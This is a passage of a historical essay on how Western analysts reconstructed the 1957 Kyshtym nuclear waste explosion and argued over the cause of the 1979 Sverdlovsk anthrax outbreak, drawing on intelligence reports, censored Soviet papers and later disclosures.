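Some of what the informants said was accurate, though they disagreed about the date and none of them described an exploding waste tank. Kamensk-Uralsky lies about 100 kilometers northeast of Mayak, in the direction the cloud took. The March 1959 report described residents queuing for food from trucks and trains, and angry at a few leading citizens who wore personal radiation counters nobody else could get. The informant in the February 1961 report had heard that radioactive waste from a plant near Kyshtym had contaminated large areas north of Chelyabinsk. He did not know whether the explosion had been nuclear or chemical.

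The reports of December 1961 are much harder to interpret. They came from conversations with a woman who had been in a Chelyabinsk hospital and had heard about the explosion from patients and staff. According to one report, Soviet radio and newspapers blamed the United States for putting poison in the air. The newspaper article *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported that the antinuclear group Critical Mass took this account to describe a second nuclear accident. The account could equally describe the events of 1957, garbled by several retellings.

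The CIA's reports of the accident came entirely from what people said, including Soviet citizens who were chatting at a fair and may not have known who was listening. Many people inside the country noticed the fallout, but it did not reach anyone abroad who could measure it. Foreigners therefore had rumors of a release but no sample from which to date it or work out what process had produced it.

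### Photographs from the U-2

Rabl writes that by 1960 informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of what had happened. The agency was interested in photographing Soviet nuclear sites. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Henry Lowenhaupt recalled choosing targets for the first such flights by the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, in late August 1957, a month before the explosion. His main target was a different secret city, near Tomsk in Siberia. The flights over the Soviet Union ended after a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, north of Mayak, on 1 May 1960.

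Photographs probably did not give the CIA a clear picture of the accident, though they might well have shown demolished villages and abandoned fields. The agency's 1961 reports still contained several incompatible versions, and it was still rejecting the true cause in 1978. Analysts also had to know where to look. In December 1976, a month after the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in a British magazine, the CIA's photo analysts searched for a nuclear waste burial ground near a town called Blagoveshchensk and found none. The town is west of the Urals, while Mayak is east of them.

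### Did the accident expose Mayak?

The explosion probably did not reveal the plant to the CIA. The agency called the closed city "Kyshtym", and *Cold War Atomic Intel* lists that name beside the city's function, producing plutonium. According to an undated CIA summary in the NRC file, the restricted area covered 2,700 square kilometers, and 70,000 prisoners from 12 labor camps built the plant between 1945 and 1948. Part of the summary evidently came from a man who had worked on the underground workshops until he left his camp. Some of it sounds fanciful, such as a reactor in a tunnel beneath a river with only its smokestack showing. The summary mentions the explosion in only one sentence, which misdates it to the spring of 1958.

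CIA analysts were also studying the Urals plants, and a magazine photograph and an official announcement gave them more to work with than the explosion did, though it was one of the largest radioactive releases in history. In August 1958 a colleague showed Lowenhaupt a photograph he had found in the popular Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* of the control room of the Urals electricity network. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how he used it to work out how much power the region's atomic plants received. A month later, at a conference in Geneva, Soviet officials announced that they had opened an atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia". Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia* calls this the key to understanding how the Soviet Union made plutonium for its weapons.

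Brown credits Medvedev's book about the accident with the first public mention of the closed city. So the accident exposed Mayak to ordinary readers only about twenty years later, and only because Medvedev, who knew the rumors, went looking for proof.

### Why the CIA said nothing

The CIA had heard of the accident by May 1958 but made nothing public until 1977. That November, it answered a Freedom of Information Act request from Critical Mass, and the group accused it of hiding the disaster. Many writers have since said that the agency kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. Rabl repeats this and adds that the agency wanted to avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium works, which had its own waste tanks.

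The best evidence for this is CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a memo to the agency's director. A panel of advisers had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated stories in the press. The memo recommended against it because Americans were arguing intensely about nuclear power and radioactive waste storage, and the CIA might "get caught in the middle". The politics of nuclear power therefore influenced the agency at least once. But the memo dates from October 1978, almost a year after the agency had released its reports, and it expresses concern for the CIA rather than the industry. It cannot show why officials kept quiet in 1958, when the United States had only just opened its first full-scale nuclear power station.

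The CIA gave the protection of sources as a reason for withholding information. In 1977 it released eleven of its documents with passages removed and withheld fifteen others entirely, all but one of them older than Medvedev's article. For each of the fifteen it cited the laws that protect intelligence sources and methods, which also cover details of its staff and organization. The concern was reasonable, since an informant's travels or job could identify him to the Soviet police, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold the basic story. The CIA could have said that several Soviet visitors to Brussels had described an explosion near Chelyabinsk without identifying any of them.

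The poor quality of the reports explains more. An official at the government's energy research agency who reviewed the matter in February 1977 called them "rumor-like" and very vague, and in its 1978 memo the CIA dismissed most of them as exaggerated or whimsical hearsay. One informant, interviewed in January 1977, thought the cause might have been a 20-megaton bomb that the Soviet air force had dropped on a specially built city populated by goats and sheep. An agency that announced a Soviet disaster based on the 1958 report would have got both the date and the type of explosion wrong. This argument is weaker after 1961, because by then separate informants had described contaminated land in the same province and the removal of whole villages.

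Ordinary secrecy can account for the rest. The CIA did not normally publish what it learned about Soviet nuclear sites, whether or not it had any bearing on American power stations. The National Security Archive has published a 1957 intelligence report based on a witness's account of what was probably the first Soviet test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb. That report stayed classified for decades, although its release would not have embarrassed any American power company. The CIA also had an obvious reason to publicize Kyshtym, because the news would have embarrassed Moscow. The silence before 1976 most likely lasted because the reports were classified from the start and were too weak for anyone to push for their release. A wish to protect the industry may have played some part, but nobody has produced a document from those years showing that it did.

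The industry's interests are easier to see after 1976. In January 1978 Dale Myers, an under secretary at the Department of Energy, told a congressman that his department had known of the reported accident for some time. He denied that the CIA reports gave any reason to blame radioactive waste, and wrote that the department's safety studies had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" of that kind. The CIA's memo likewise called an explosion in a waste store scientifically incredible. The department and the CIA were both wrong, and the department had an obvious interest in believing that waste tanks could not explode. Its mistake may still have been honest, because American plants did not use the acetate process and so did not have the fuel that blew up at Mayak.

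The Soviet government did not officially admit the accident until 1989, 31 years after the talk in Brussels. In 1978 American nuclear safety officials visiting the Soviet Union showed their hosts a New York Times article about the accident and asked about it several times. The hosts replied that they knew of no such incident and that their agencies dealt only with peaceful power stations.

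## How Kyshtym was reconstructed from published papers, 1976 to 1989

The Kyshtym explosion first attracted wide attention through an essay by the biologist Zhores Medvedev on how Soviet scientists had come to oppose their government. The British weekly New Scientist published it on 4 November 1976. Medvedev had lived in London since 1973. The Soviet authorities had earlier put him in a psychiatric hospital for writing a book attacking Trofim Lysenko, Stalin's favorite biologist. In *Two decades of dissidence*, Medvedev (1976) wrote that one cause of the scientists' opposition was a nuclear catastrophe in the Urals in 1958.

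Medvedev said that the nuclear industry had for years buried reactor waste in shallow ground a few dozen miles from the town of Blagoveshchensk. By his account, nuclear reactions overheated the waste until it exploded "like a violent volcano", wind carried the dust hundreds of miles, tens of thousands of people were affected and hundreds died. He gave no source for any of this. He added that scientists at biological stations on the edge of the closed zone were now studying the damage to plants and animals, which turned out to be the most useful detail because biologists publish their research.

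Solidarity's *Before Chernobyl* (1978), an article in a radical London magazine, called Medvedev's disclosure almost inadvertent. He had assumed that Western experts already knew. A few days after the disclosure, a reporter asked Sir John Hill, chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, about the story. Hill called it rubbish, "pure science fiction" and "a figment of the imagination". Patterson (1979) recalled these remarks in a sympathetic review of the book Medvedev wrote in reply.

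American officials were more guarded. In a February 1977 memo in the NRC file, an official at the government's energy research agency noted that the agency knew of no Soviet nuclear site near Blagoveshchensk and that Medvedev had never claimed to have been there. The caution was reasonable because the article gave the wrong town and year, and readers could not check the rest.

In December 1976 Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel, gave the first eyewitness account under a real name, in a letter to the Jerusalem Post. He described a drive he had made from Chelyabinsk to Sverdlovsk. About 100 kilometers short of Sverdlovsk, a sign told drivers to go through the next 20 or 30 kilometers at top speed without stopping. He saw no fields, herds or people, "only the chimneys of destroyed houses". Soran and Stillman date the drive to 1960, but *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear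 Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1979) dates it to 1961.

When Soran and Stillman wrote to him, Tumerman separated what he had seen from what he had heard. He had seen at least 100 to 150 square kilometers of land with razed villages and no farming. People in the region had told him about an explosion at a military nuclear plant near Kyshtym, but none of them knew what kind of explosion it was. His evidence therefore established that an empty zone existed and suggested a better location than Blagoveshchensk, but it did not establish the cause.

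### Finding a place that the papers did not name

Medvedev answered his critics by reading Soviet scientific journals. In 1958 an old professor of his had invited him to work at one of the secret stations that studied the contaminated land. He refused because the job came with strict censorship and a ban on publishing, but he knew who had accepted. Patterson writes that their names vanished from the journals until the late 1960s, when the censors relaxed enough to let them publish.

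Soviet papers described radioactive lakes, soil, fish, deer and trees without saying where any of them were. They referred to the land as experimentally contaminated, or as having received a single treatment. Stanley Auerbach, an ecologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, later repeated the search with colleagues and found at least 115 such articles, scattered over many journals and about ten years. Only one mentioned Chelyabinsk province. Auerbach explained the reasoning to American regulators in May 1979, and the transcript is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979).

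There was too much radioactivity for these to be ordinary experiments. Some of the land had 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square meter. An experimenter would have to spread 34 curies on open ground to reach that level on a single hectare, and Auerbach thought it unlikely that anyone who knew the hazards would do so.

Animals and lakes gave a rough idea of the size of the contaminated area. The researchers had collected 21 contaminated deer. Deer range widely, and a population large enough to lose that many needs a lot of land. Three lakes recurred in papers from the 1960s, with areas from 4.5 to about 20 square kilometers. The largest was too big to have been contaminated deliberately for an experiment on fish.

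To find the place, Auerbach's group listed the plants, animals and soils in the papers and looked them up in Russian works on where species live. Only one area in the country, in Chelyabinsk province, had the same combination of trees, soils and lakes. Medvedev had identified the same province by the same method, and put the contaminated zone east of Kyshtym.

When a paper gave both the year of sampling and how long the radioactivity had been in the ground, subtraction gave the approximate year of the event. Auerbach estimated that the radioactivity had decayed for 9 to 12 years before the studies on land, which began to appear in the mid-1960s, so the event most likely happened in the middle or late 1950s.

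#### The dead forest

Patterson was most startled by one example in Medvedev's book, *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals*. Soviet researchers had reported an "experiment" in which radiation killed entire stands of mature trees, and killed younger trees in only three years. The effect was worse on the windward side.

Scientists can irradiate a forest experimentally by placing a radioactive source among the trees or treating the soil. The damage then decreases with distance from the source, and wind direction makes little difference. Heavier damage on the windward side suggests that the wind brought the material and that the outermost trees caught most of it. The forest had therefore probably stood in the path of a radioactive cloud, close enough to its origin for the dose to be lethal. Many pines did die close to Mayak. But the cause of the cloud could not be determined from the dead trees, and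 it could still have come from a dirty smokestack.

#### The lake with too much strontium

Medvedev was less reliable on quantities. A paper by Il'enko described a lake with about 0.2 microcuries of radioactivity per liter. Medvedev assumed that the lake had no outlet and had collected strontium-90 from all the surrounding land, and he calculated a total of a billion curies. Auerbach's group estimated between 100,000 and a million curies.

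Multiplying the concentration by the volume gives a rough check. If the lake covered 20 square kilometers and was 5 meters deep, it would hold 100 billion liters of water containing 20,000 curies. Mud on the bottom could hold more, but hardly 50,000 times as much. Auerbach also pointed out that the Soviet Union had too few reactors in the late 1950s to have made a billion curies of strontium-90. *Radiation Accidents in the Southern Urals (1949–1967) and Their Consequences*, a Russian-language study by Soyfer, Degteva and colleagues written after the secrecy ended, puts all the radioactive waste stored around Mayak after forty years of production at about a billion curies.

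Another of Auerbach's objections to the lake as evidence was that it might have belonged to the network of reservoirs the plant used for liquid waste, in which case some of its strontium did not come from an explosion.

#### What the censors left in

The censors kept out the location and any mention of an accident, but they could not remove the species, soil types, lake sizes or radiation measurements without ruining the papers, because those were the findings. Each of these facts fits many places, but fewer places fit all of them. If the trees, soils and lakes each matched a tenth of the Soviet Union, independently of one another, all three together would match a thousandth of it, or about 22,000 of its 22 million square kilometers. In reality certain trees grow on certain soils, so each new fact narrows the search by less than this. But a hundred papers contain a great many facts, and a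 censor who approved the papers one at a time over ten years would probably not have noticed how much they revealed together.

The papers did not reveal the accident to readers who had no reason to suspect it. Soviet scientists presented one of these studies at an international conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1971, in a session chaired by Sir John Hill, and nobody asked a question about it. Medvedev saw the significance of such work because he had heard about the accident and knew the authors. Kyshtym became public because an émigré chose to talk and Soviet scientists had unintentionally leaked data about it. Without the data, Medvedev would have had only a rumor, and Hill's dismissal might have ended the matter.

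### The Oak Ridge study

Medvedev lectured at Oak Ridge in late 1977, and Auerbach began his own study with John Trabalka and Dean Eyman. They used journals, accounts from former Soviet citizens, and newly released CIA reports, and eventually reviewed more than 150 articles. At the 1979 briefing, one of the regulators pressed Auerbach on whether he had seen secret intelligence. He was evasive at first, but said that no such material had altered what he was about to tell them.

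Their most original contribution was to work out what kind of waste had escaped. Medvedev had blamed waste that had lain in the ground for years. But in one of the lake studies the dominant radionuclide at the start was the short-lived cerium-144. Comparing it with the long-lived strontium-90 gives the age of the waste, much as comparing two forms of cerium gives the age of a bomb's fallout. Starting from roughly equal numbers of atoms, the cerium is at first about 37 times as active:

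activity of cerium-144 ÷ activity of strontium-90 ≈ 37 × 2^(−t/293), where t is the age in days.

The ratio of cerium to strontium activity is about 16 after one year and 7 after two. It falls below 1 after a little more than four years and below 0.01 after ten. Real waste departs somewhat from these figures because a reactor makes both elements over many months. Auerbach's group concluded that the waste was one or two years old when it escaped.

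The other clue was the shortage of cesium. Fission makes about as much cesium-137 as strontium-90, and their half-lives are so similar that the ratio stays close to one for decades. In the Soviet studies on land, strontium was more than 100 times as active as cesium. Decay can't produce such a difference, so something had removed the cesium before the release. Auerbach suggested that it had boiled off during a hot stage of processing, or that the plant had extracted it on purpose. A Soviet publication had mentioned using large amounts of cesium-137 to sterilize food.

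This made a reactor accident less likely, because a damaged reactor would have released both elements. The best remaining candidate was a store of highly radioactive waste at a plant that extracted plutonium. Auerbach was unsure how such a store could have exploded. His suggestions included an accidental nuclear chain reaction, a buildup of hydrogen, and nitrates reacting with leftover solvent. He reminded the regulators that ammonium nitrate had devastated Texas City in 1947. He also thought a slow release into the water remained possible.

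The group was also cautious about the size of the area. In May 1979 Auerbach said only that more than 25 square kilometers had at least about a millicurie of strontium-90 per square meter. The final estimate, as Soyfer and colleagues summarize it, was more than 1,000 square kilometers of contaminated land, and the names of almost 30 settlements had disappeared from Soviet maps after 1957. The big cities had not been emptied, however, since Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk had kept growing.

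In 1980, Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach published a version of the Oak Ridge study in *Science* under the same title, *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident*. It described the contaminated zone and the accident as apparently confirmed. Oak Ridge belonged to the Department of Energy, which had dismissed the idea of a waste explosion two years earlier.

### The doubts at Los Alamos

Medvedev also spoke at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, where he made less of an impression. Its director, Harold Agnew, and the physicist Edward Teller challenged him to produce "concrete evidence". Patterson wondered what evidence they would accept from an exile who could not return to investigate.

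W. Stratton and colleagues, who were also skeptical, gave their reasons in *Science* in 1979. According to excerpts in Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters*, they thought an exploding tank "most improbable" because engineers can calculate exactly how much heat the waste gives off and build cooling to match. They proposed instead that the fallout came from large bomb tests, perhaps at the Novaya Zemlya test site, more than 1,000 miles to the north. They also found it hard to believe that only one person would have talked about such a disaster in over 20 years.

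The last point was already out of date, since Tumerman had spoken up in 1976 and the CIA had released reports from several informants in 1977. Bomb tests were a poor explanation because a bomb makes plenty of cesium-137. The argument about cooling depended on the tank's operators keeping the cooling on, which they had not done.

Soran and Stillman, who prepared their 1982 study at the Department of Energy's request, accepted that a contaminated area existed but rejected a waste accident as the cause. They assumed that the Soviet plant had copied the American one at Hanford and asked how a carelessly run copy would affect its surroundings. Hanford discharged its reactor cooling water into the Columbia River, which carries about 121,000 cubic feet a second. They estimated that the Techa River carries about 100, so the same practice there would leave a great deal of radioactivity along the banks.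 A comparison of maps from 1955 and 1973 showed new dams, diversion canals and two large ponds that had covered several villages, which looked like an expensive attempt to contain the contamination.

Soran and Stillman explained Tumerman's empty landscape in a similar way. Informants had described a smokestack 150 meters high whose yellowish fumes killed grass and trees for 15 to 20 kilometers around. Soran and Stillman supposed that the authorities had moved farmers away from the poisoned river and burned their houses to stop them from returning. To explain fallout farther away, they suggested that a pond of liquid waste had dried out and the wind had picked up the radioactive clay left behind. They allowed that ammonium nitrate and a solvent in the clay might have exploded, but they thought the most probable story was "a series of relatively minor incidents, embellished by rumor" on top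 of years of sloppy practice.

Much of this was right. Soyfer and colleagues report that the plant put 2.75 million curies into the Techa between 1949 and 1956, about 95 percent of it in the roughly 20 months from March 1950. That is more than the 2 million curies that the cloud carried off the site in 1957. The dried-out pond was also a good guess, though the date was off by ten years. In the spring of 1967, wind blew about 600 curies of radioactive dust off the exposed shore of Lake Karachay, which the plant used for liquid waste, and spread it over some 2,700 square kilometers.

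But the isotopes that Oak Ridge had analyzed did not match the pond's contents. Soran and Stillman expected strontium and cesium to collect together in its deepest part, and the dust of 1967 consisted mainly of the two, but the earlier contamination on land had hardly any cesium. The Soviet ecologists had also described a single treatment, which would be an odd description of years of smoke and contaminated water. Soran and Stillman were right about chronic pollution but had no good reason to think it explained everything.

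### What the CIA chose not to publish

The CIA could have settled at least whether an accident had happened. In an October 1978 memo advising against an unclassified account, the agency privately accepted that Medvedev's writings were "undoubtedly based on events related to the Kyshtym accident", although it called his conclusions greatly exaggerated. Its author saw no pressure on the agency to release anything. So the public debate about whether the accident was real continued for years.

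However, an official account might not have helped identify the cause. The memo ruled out a waste explosion and referred to a "nuclear reactor accident". If the CIA had published that, many people would have taken it as authoritative and been led away from the waste tank. By the following spring, ecologists working from published papers were closer to the truth.

### The admission of 1989

The Soviet Union admitted the accident on 16 June 1989, during a local argument about a proposed nuclear power station in the southern Urals. Boris Nikipelov, first deputy head of the ministry that built nuclear weapons, told a news conference that a tank of radioactive waste had blown up in September 1957. The Los Angeles Times quoted him as calling it a "chemical explosion". The official news agency Tass reported his statement and said there had been no casualties.

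Tass put the release at about 2 million curies, compared with 50 million for Chernobyl, according to the Deseret News' *USSR admits 57 n blast at weapons plant*. The Kyshtym figure counted only the tenth of the radioactivity that had left the site. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (1989) describes a trip in early July on which American scientists visited the plutonium complex and a missile-defense site in Kazakhstan. Soviet specialists wrote a technical account, which the IAEA circulated as *Report On a Radiological Accident in the Southern Urals*.

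These disclosures and later Russian studies make it possible to check the reconstructions.

| | Medvedev | Trabalka and colleagues | Soviet and Russian disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1958 | Winter of 1957–58 | 29 September 1957 |
| Place | Near Blagoveshchensk, later corrected to east of Kyshtym | Chelyabinsk province | Mayak, east of Kyshtym |
| Age of the waste | Many years | One or two years | About one year |
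| Cause | Nuclear reactions in buried waste | Probably an accident in a waste store, of uncertain type | Chemical explosion in an uncooled tank |
| Contaminated area | More than 1,000 square miles (2,600 square kilometers) | More than 1,000 square kilometers | 1,000 or 23,000 square kilometers, depending on the threshold |

The estimates of the contaminated area are closer than they look. Soyfer and colleagues give 1,000 square kilometers for land with more than 2 curies of strontium-90 per square kilometer, and 23,000 for land with more than 0.1 curies. Medvedev's figure lies between the two. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit ’57 A-Plant Blast* that Tass described a trail 65 miles long and 5 to 6 miles wide. That is roughly 1,000 square kilometers, close to Soyfer's smaller figure.

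The Oak Ridge group's most impressive success was deducing a step in a secret Soviet chemical process from measurements of soil and plants. The group inferred that cesium had been removed from the waste, and a 2017 study by Akleyev and colleagues, which Understanding Society quotes, confirms that the waste was low in cesium-137 because the plant had extracted it.

Medvedev was right about the main point, that stored nuclear waste had exploded and contaminated a large area, and his critics at Los Alamos were wrong about it. He was wrong about the mechanism and about the waste being buried in the ground. His claim of hundreds of deaths has not held up for the residents either. Akleyev and colleagues attribute to radiation about 27 of the 1,426 cancers they counted among people exposed to the fallout, and they found no excess of leukemia deaths over 30 years. Nobody can rule out hundreds of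 deaths among the people who cleaned up the site. Soyfer and colleagues mention a cautious estimate of 20,000 cleanup workers, apparently including prisoners, conscripts and police officers, and doubt that the exact number will ever be known.

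## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and the dispute over its cause, 1979 to 1988

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million north of Mayak, began dying of anthrax. Five patients reached the hospital on 4 April, and five to ten more arrived each day until the 13th. New cases then became rarer but continued until mid-May. The Soviet doctors in charge counted 96 cases and 64 deaths, though foreigners did not see those figures until 1986. According to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, scientists who worked in the city in 1992 and 1993 concluded that spores had escaped from a military laboratory. Outsiders had argued for years over two explanations, and the wrong one was quite reasonable to believe.

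Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. The bacterium forms spores that survive in soil for years, and people usually catch the disease by handling or eating an infected animal. Most skin infections heal, but infection through the gut or lungs usually kills people who go untreated.

The authorities told local people about the disease. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988), the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson relayed the Soviet doctors' account of their response. They treated patients in a special unit at Hospital 40 and vaccinated people they thought at risk. Roadblocks kept uninspected meat out of the city. Workers killed about 300 stray dogs and burned about 30 buildings where owners might have slaughtered sick animals. A leaflet dated 18 April explained anthrax and told residents not to buy meat from private sellers.

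The KGB also seized doctors' records, according to *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Statecraft's interview with Meselson. A doctor who later left the country could therefore describe the outbreak but had no records to support the account.

### How the news reached the West

In October 1979 *Possev*, a Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt, published the first press report of the germ accident, a short unsigned story that wrongly placed it in Novosibirsk, in Siberia. The British magazine *Now!* turned it into a cover story. In January 1980 *Possev* placed the accident in Sverdlovsk instead, reporting that an explosion at a military site in early April 1979 had released a cloud of bacteria and that roughly a thousand people had died. The anonymous author admitted to piecing the story together from rumors. In February the West German tabloid *Bild Zeitung* brought it to a mass audience.

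By 15 October 1979, the CIA had reported the account of a Soviet émigré who said an accident at a germ warfare institute in Sverdlovsk had killed 40 to 60 people in May. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton 2001) uses declassified papers to show that analysts at first thought the evidence too thin to blame a weapons accident. When more reports arrived, they went back to satellite photographs and intercepted messages from the spring. They found what could be roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military base in the southwest of the city, and signs that the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited.

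Compound 19 was already known abroad. German intelligence had listed a military microbiology laboratory in Sverdlovsk during the Second World War, and American newspapers had named the city as a suspected weapons site before 1979. The outbreak therefore drew more attention to the laboratory's work than to its location.

### The question to Moscow

On 17 March 1980 the American ambassador, Thomas Watson, asked the Soviet foreign ministry what had happened. The next day the State Department spoke publicly of "disturbing indications" that Moscow might have broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

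Moscow replied on 20 March 1980, and the U.S. Embassy's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) gives the reply in translation. Viktor Komplektov, a foreign ministry official, said that an ordinary outbreak had occurred among animals and that people had caught the intestinal form from meat sold without veterinary checks. He said that newspapers had printed warnings, that no quarantine had been imposed, and that the matter had no bearing on the Biological Weapons Convention. Moscow had acknowledged the outbreak within a year, but did not admit its cause until 1992.

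Komplektov also complained that the ambassador's words had reached the press within 24 hours. The timing looked hostile to him because a conference reviewing the convention was about to close in Geneva. The Americans replied that they had to ask now because the conference was about to close. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* treated the affair as another case of the Carter administration overreacting and sending mixed signals. Meselson said some people thought the publicity had spoiled any chance of a frank answer in private. That is possible, but a government that had broken the treaty had little reason to be frank in private either.

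Two Soviet articles followed that year. One, in a medical journal, blamed contaminated animal feed but did not give the number of patients or mention deaths. The other, in a legal magazine, described the trial of two people who had slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat.

### Bad meat or a cloud of spores

Each explanation implied a different pattern of illness.

| | Contaminated meat | Spores in the air from Compound 19 |
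|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Damage mainly in the intestines, plus skin sores on people who butchered animals | Damage mainly in the chest |
| Timing | Cases over many weeks, as people ate stored meat | Cases within about a week of one day, by the textbooks of the time |
| Place | Wherever the meat was sold, often with several cases in a family | Downwind of the base, at home or at work |
| Animals | Sick before the people, on farms that used the same feed | Sick at about the same time as the people, along the path of the wind |

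Inhaled anthrax spores can take weeks to cause illness, but this did not affect the dispute until the 1990s. Textbooks had given an incubation period of five to seven days, and patients had kept arriving for six weeks. The timing therefore seemed to favor contaminated meat, which people could have stored and eaten over several weeks, over a cloud of spores that would have passed quickly. American analysts answered that the early victims had inhaled spores and the later ones had eaten meat from cattle infected by the same cloud, which made their theory consistent with the timing but more complicated.

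In both forms of the disease, the bacteria release a toxin that spreads through the blood, so patients have similar symptoms. Telling the forms apart requires an autopsy, and only Soviet doctors had done any. The CIA had an account from a physician who had been in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and later emigrated to Israel. He believed the victims had inhaled the bacteria, but he had not treated any of them and was relying on what friends had told him.

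A map of the victims would have been more useful, but nobody in the West knew where they lived or worked. Sick livestock proved little by themselves because anthrax was common in the region. Soviet doctors later told Meselson of 156 outbreaks among animals in Sverdlovsk province between 1949 and 1978.

The one good clue in print was a Soviet veterinary article that named villages where sheep and cattle had caught the disease. Meselson found the villages on a map and saw that four lay in a straight line, which he guessed was a highway. An admiral at the American arms control agency noticed the line too, and he also thought the meat story might be true.

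Foreign laboratories had no sample to test either. The published papers on Kyshtym contained isotope measurements, from which ecologists could work out the age of the waste. Anthrax bacteria can't be dated by radioactive decay, and those from a Sverdlovsk victim could have come from a local sheep or a laboratory. A specialist might have found differences between the strains, but only with samples of both.

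### The case for doubt

In 1980 the CIA asked Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to renounce biological weapons in 1969, to review the evidence. He spent several days at its headquarters and left unconvinced. The official theory relied on some intestinal cases to explain the later deaths, but he saw no evidence of any in the intelligence, which came mostly secondhand from Soviet doctors, and this made him doubt how much the informants knew.

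The testimony of Donald Ellis, an American physicist who worked in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, supported those doubts less than it seemed to. Ellis drove his children to school past the police and heard nothing about anthrax until he got home. But the Soviet doctors said he arrived in mid-April, and by the 15th the hospital had already admitted 74 of its 96 cases. A foreigner could easily have missed the other 22 in a city of over a million.

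Zhores Medvedev, who had used Soviet journals to expose the Kyshtym explosion, was another skeptic. In *New Scientist* in July 1980, he traced the Western press stories back to *Possev* and complained that the "new intelligence" from Washington contained little beyond them. He argued that if 30 to 40 people had fallen victim every day for a month, as *Possev* reported, they could not all have inhaled spores from one explosion. He accepted that a laboratory accident might have started the outbreak but saw no sign of a weapon. Kaplan, who ran Pugwash, an organization where scientists from rival countries discuss arms control, sent a copy of the article to the Soviet disarmament ambassador as further reason to doubt the American charges (Kaplan 1980).

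Medvedev was right that the newspapers were copying each other. He was too hard on the intelligence agencies, which had satellite pictures and had received their own émigré report before *Possev* mentioned Sverdlovsk. But because most of the evidence was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the émigrés were independent witnesses or were repeating the same rumor.

Even proof of a leak would not have shown that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, which allows research on defenses against germ weapons. Such research, like making vaccines, involves live bacteria. Some scientists therefore accepted that spores might have escaped, but not that the Soviet Union was making weapons.

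A related accusation weakened the agencies' credibility. In the early 1980s the American government also accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, eventually found that the evidence did not support the accusation.

### The Soviet doctors explain

In August 1986 Soviet officials invited Meselson to meet four physicians who had worked on the outbreak. They included Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who had directed the response, and Vladimir Nikiforov, the specialist who had treated the patients. They gave him the first full version of the contaminated-meat explanation, and Meselson recorded it point by point in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986).

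Fodder ran short after a wet summer in 1978, so officials let private owners buy a feed supplement made from slaughterhouse waste. A plant at Aramil, southeast of the city, failed to sterilize one 29-ton lot, which went on sale on 25 March 1979. The first animal fell sick on 29 March. Owners slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat at unofficial markets. The first patients arrived on 4 April. The doctors thought infected feed made an animal ill in two or three days and infected meat made a person ill in three to five, so the dates allowed little more time than the two steps needed.

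About 30 percent of the cases were among workers at a ceramics factory in the south of the city. The doctors blamed meat sold by the factory, which they said had received 15 cattle carcasses on 8 April, at least one of them infected. By their estimate of the incubation period, buyers would have begun falling ill around 11 April, but the hospital had already admitted 45 patients by then. Meselson's notes give no dates for the factory's cases, so he could not check whether workers had fallen ill before the meat arrived.

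The ages of the victims were unexpected under either theory. Only one was a child, and two-thirds were men. The doctors said families saved scarce meat for whoever did the heaviest work, while children ate inspected meat at school.

#### How many families had two cases

The doctors also told Meselson in August that no two patients came from the same household, which is surprising if families were sharing infected meat. They estimated that between hundreds and a few thousand people had eaten it. Suppose 1,000 people ate it in households of three, and 79 fell ill at random, which was the number of intestinal cases. The expected number of pairs within a household who both fell ill is then:

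1,000 pairs × (79 ÷ 1,000)² ≈ 6.

The chance of finding no such pair is about one in 500. With 3,000 eaters, the expected number of pairs drops to two, and finding none would not be surprising. But relatives who share a meal also share whatever is in it, so finding none is less likely than this calculation suggests.

Two months later Nikiforov gave a different answer when he and his assistant, Olga Yampolskaya, met a group of American scientists in Moscow that included the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. *Special Session with Dr. V.N. Nikiforov and Dr. Olga Yampolskaya* (Rusten, 1986) records that Nikiforov thought perhaps ten families had more than one case, which would fit the meat theory well. He did not have the exact figure, and the epidemiologist who had collected the data had died the month before.

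Nikiforov's account of the lungs also changed. In August the doctors had said they were undamaged in every case, but in October he conceded that one patient had some bleeding in the lungs. He had not kept the strain and was not sure whether anyone else had. The Americans also showed them a New York Times map that marked three towns near the city, including Kashino, where the newspaper had reported more cases. Nikiforov did not know of Kashino, and Yampolskaya had not heard of any of the three.

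#### The 1988 tour

In April 1988 Burgasov, Nikiforov and a colleague, Vladimir Sergiev, presented the tainted-meat explanation to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Nikiforov showed color autopsy photographs that he had chosen. One showed many bleeding sores on a man's intestines, which looked like strong evidence that he had eaten tainted meat, but other victims had only one such sore or none.

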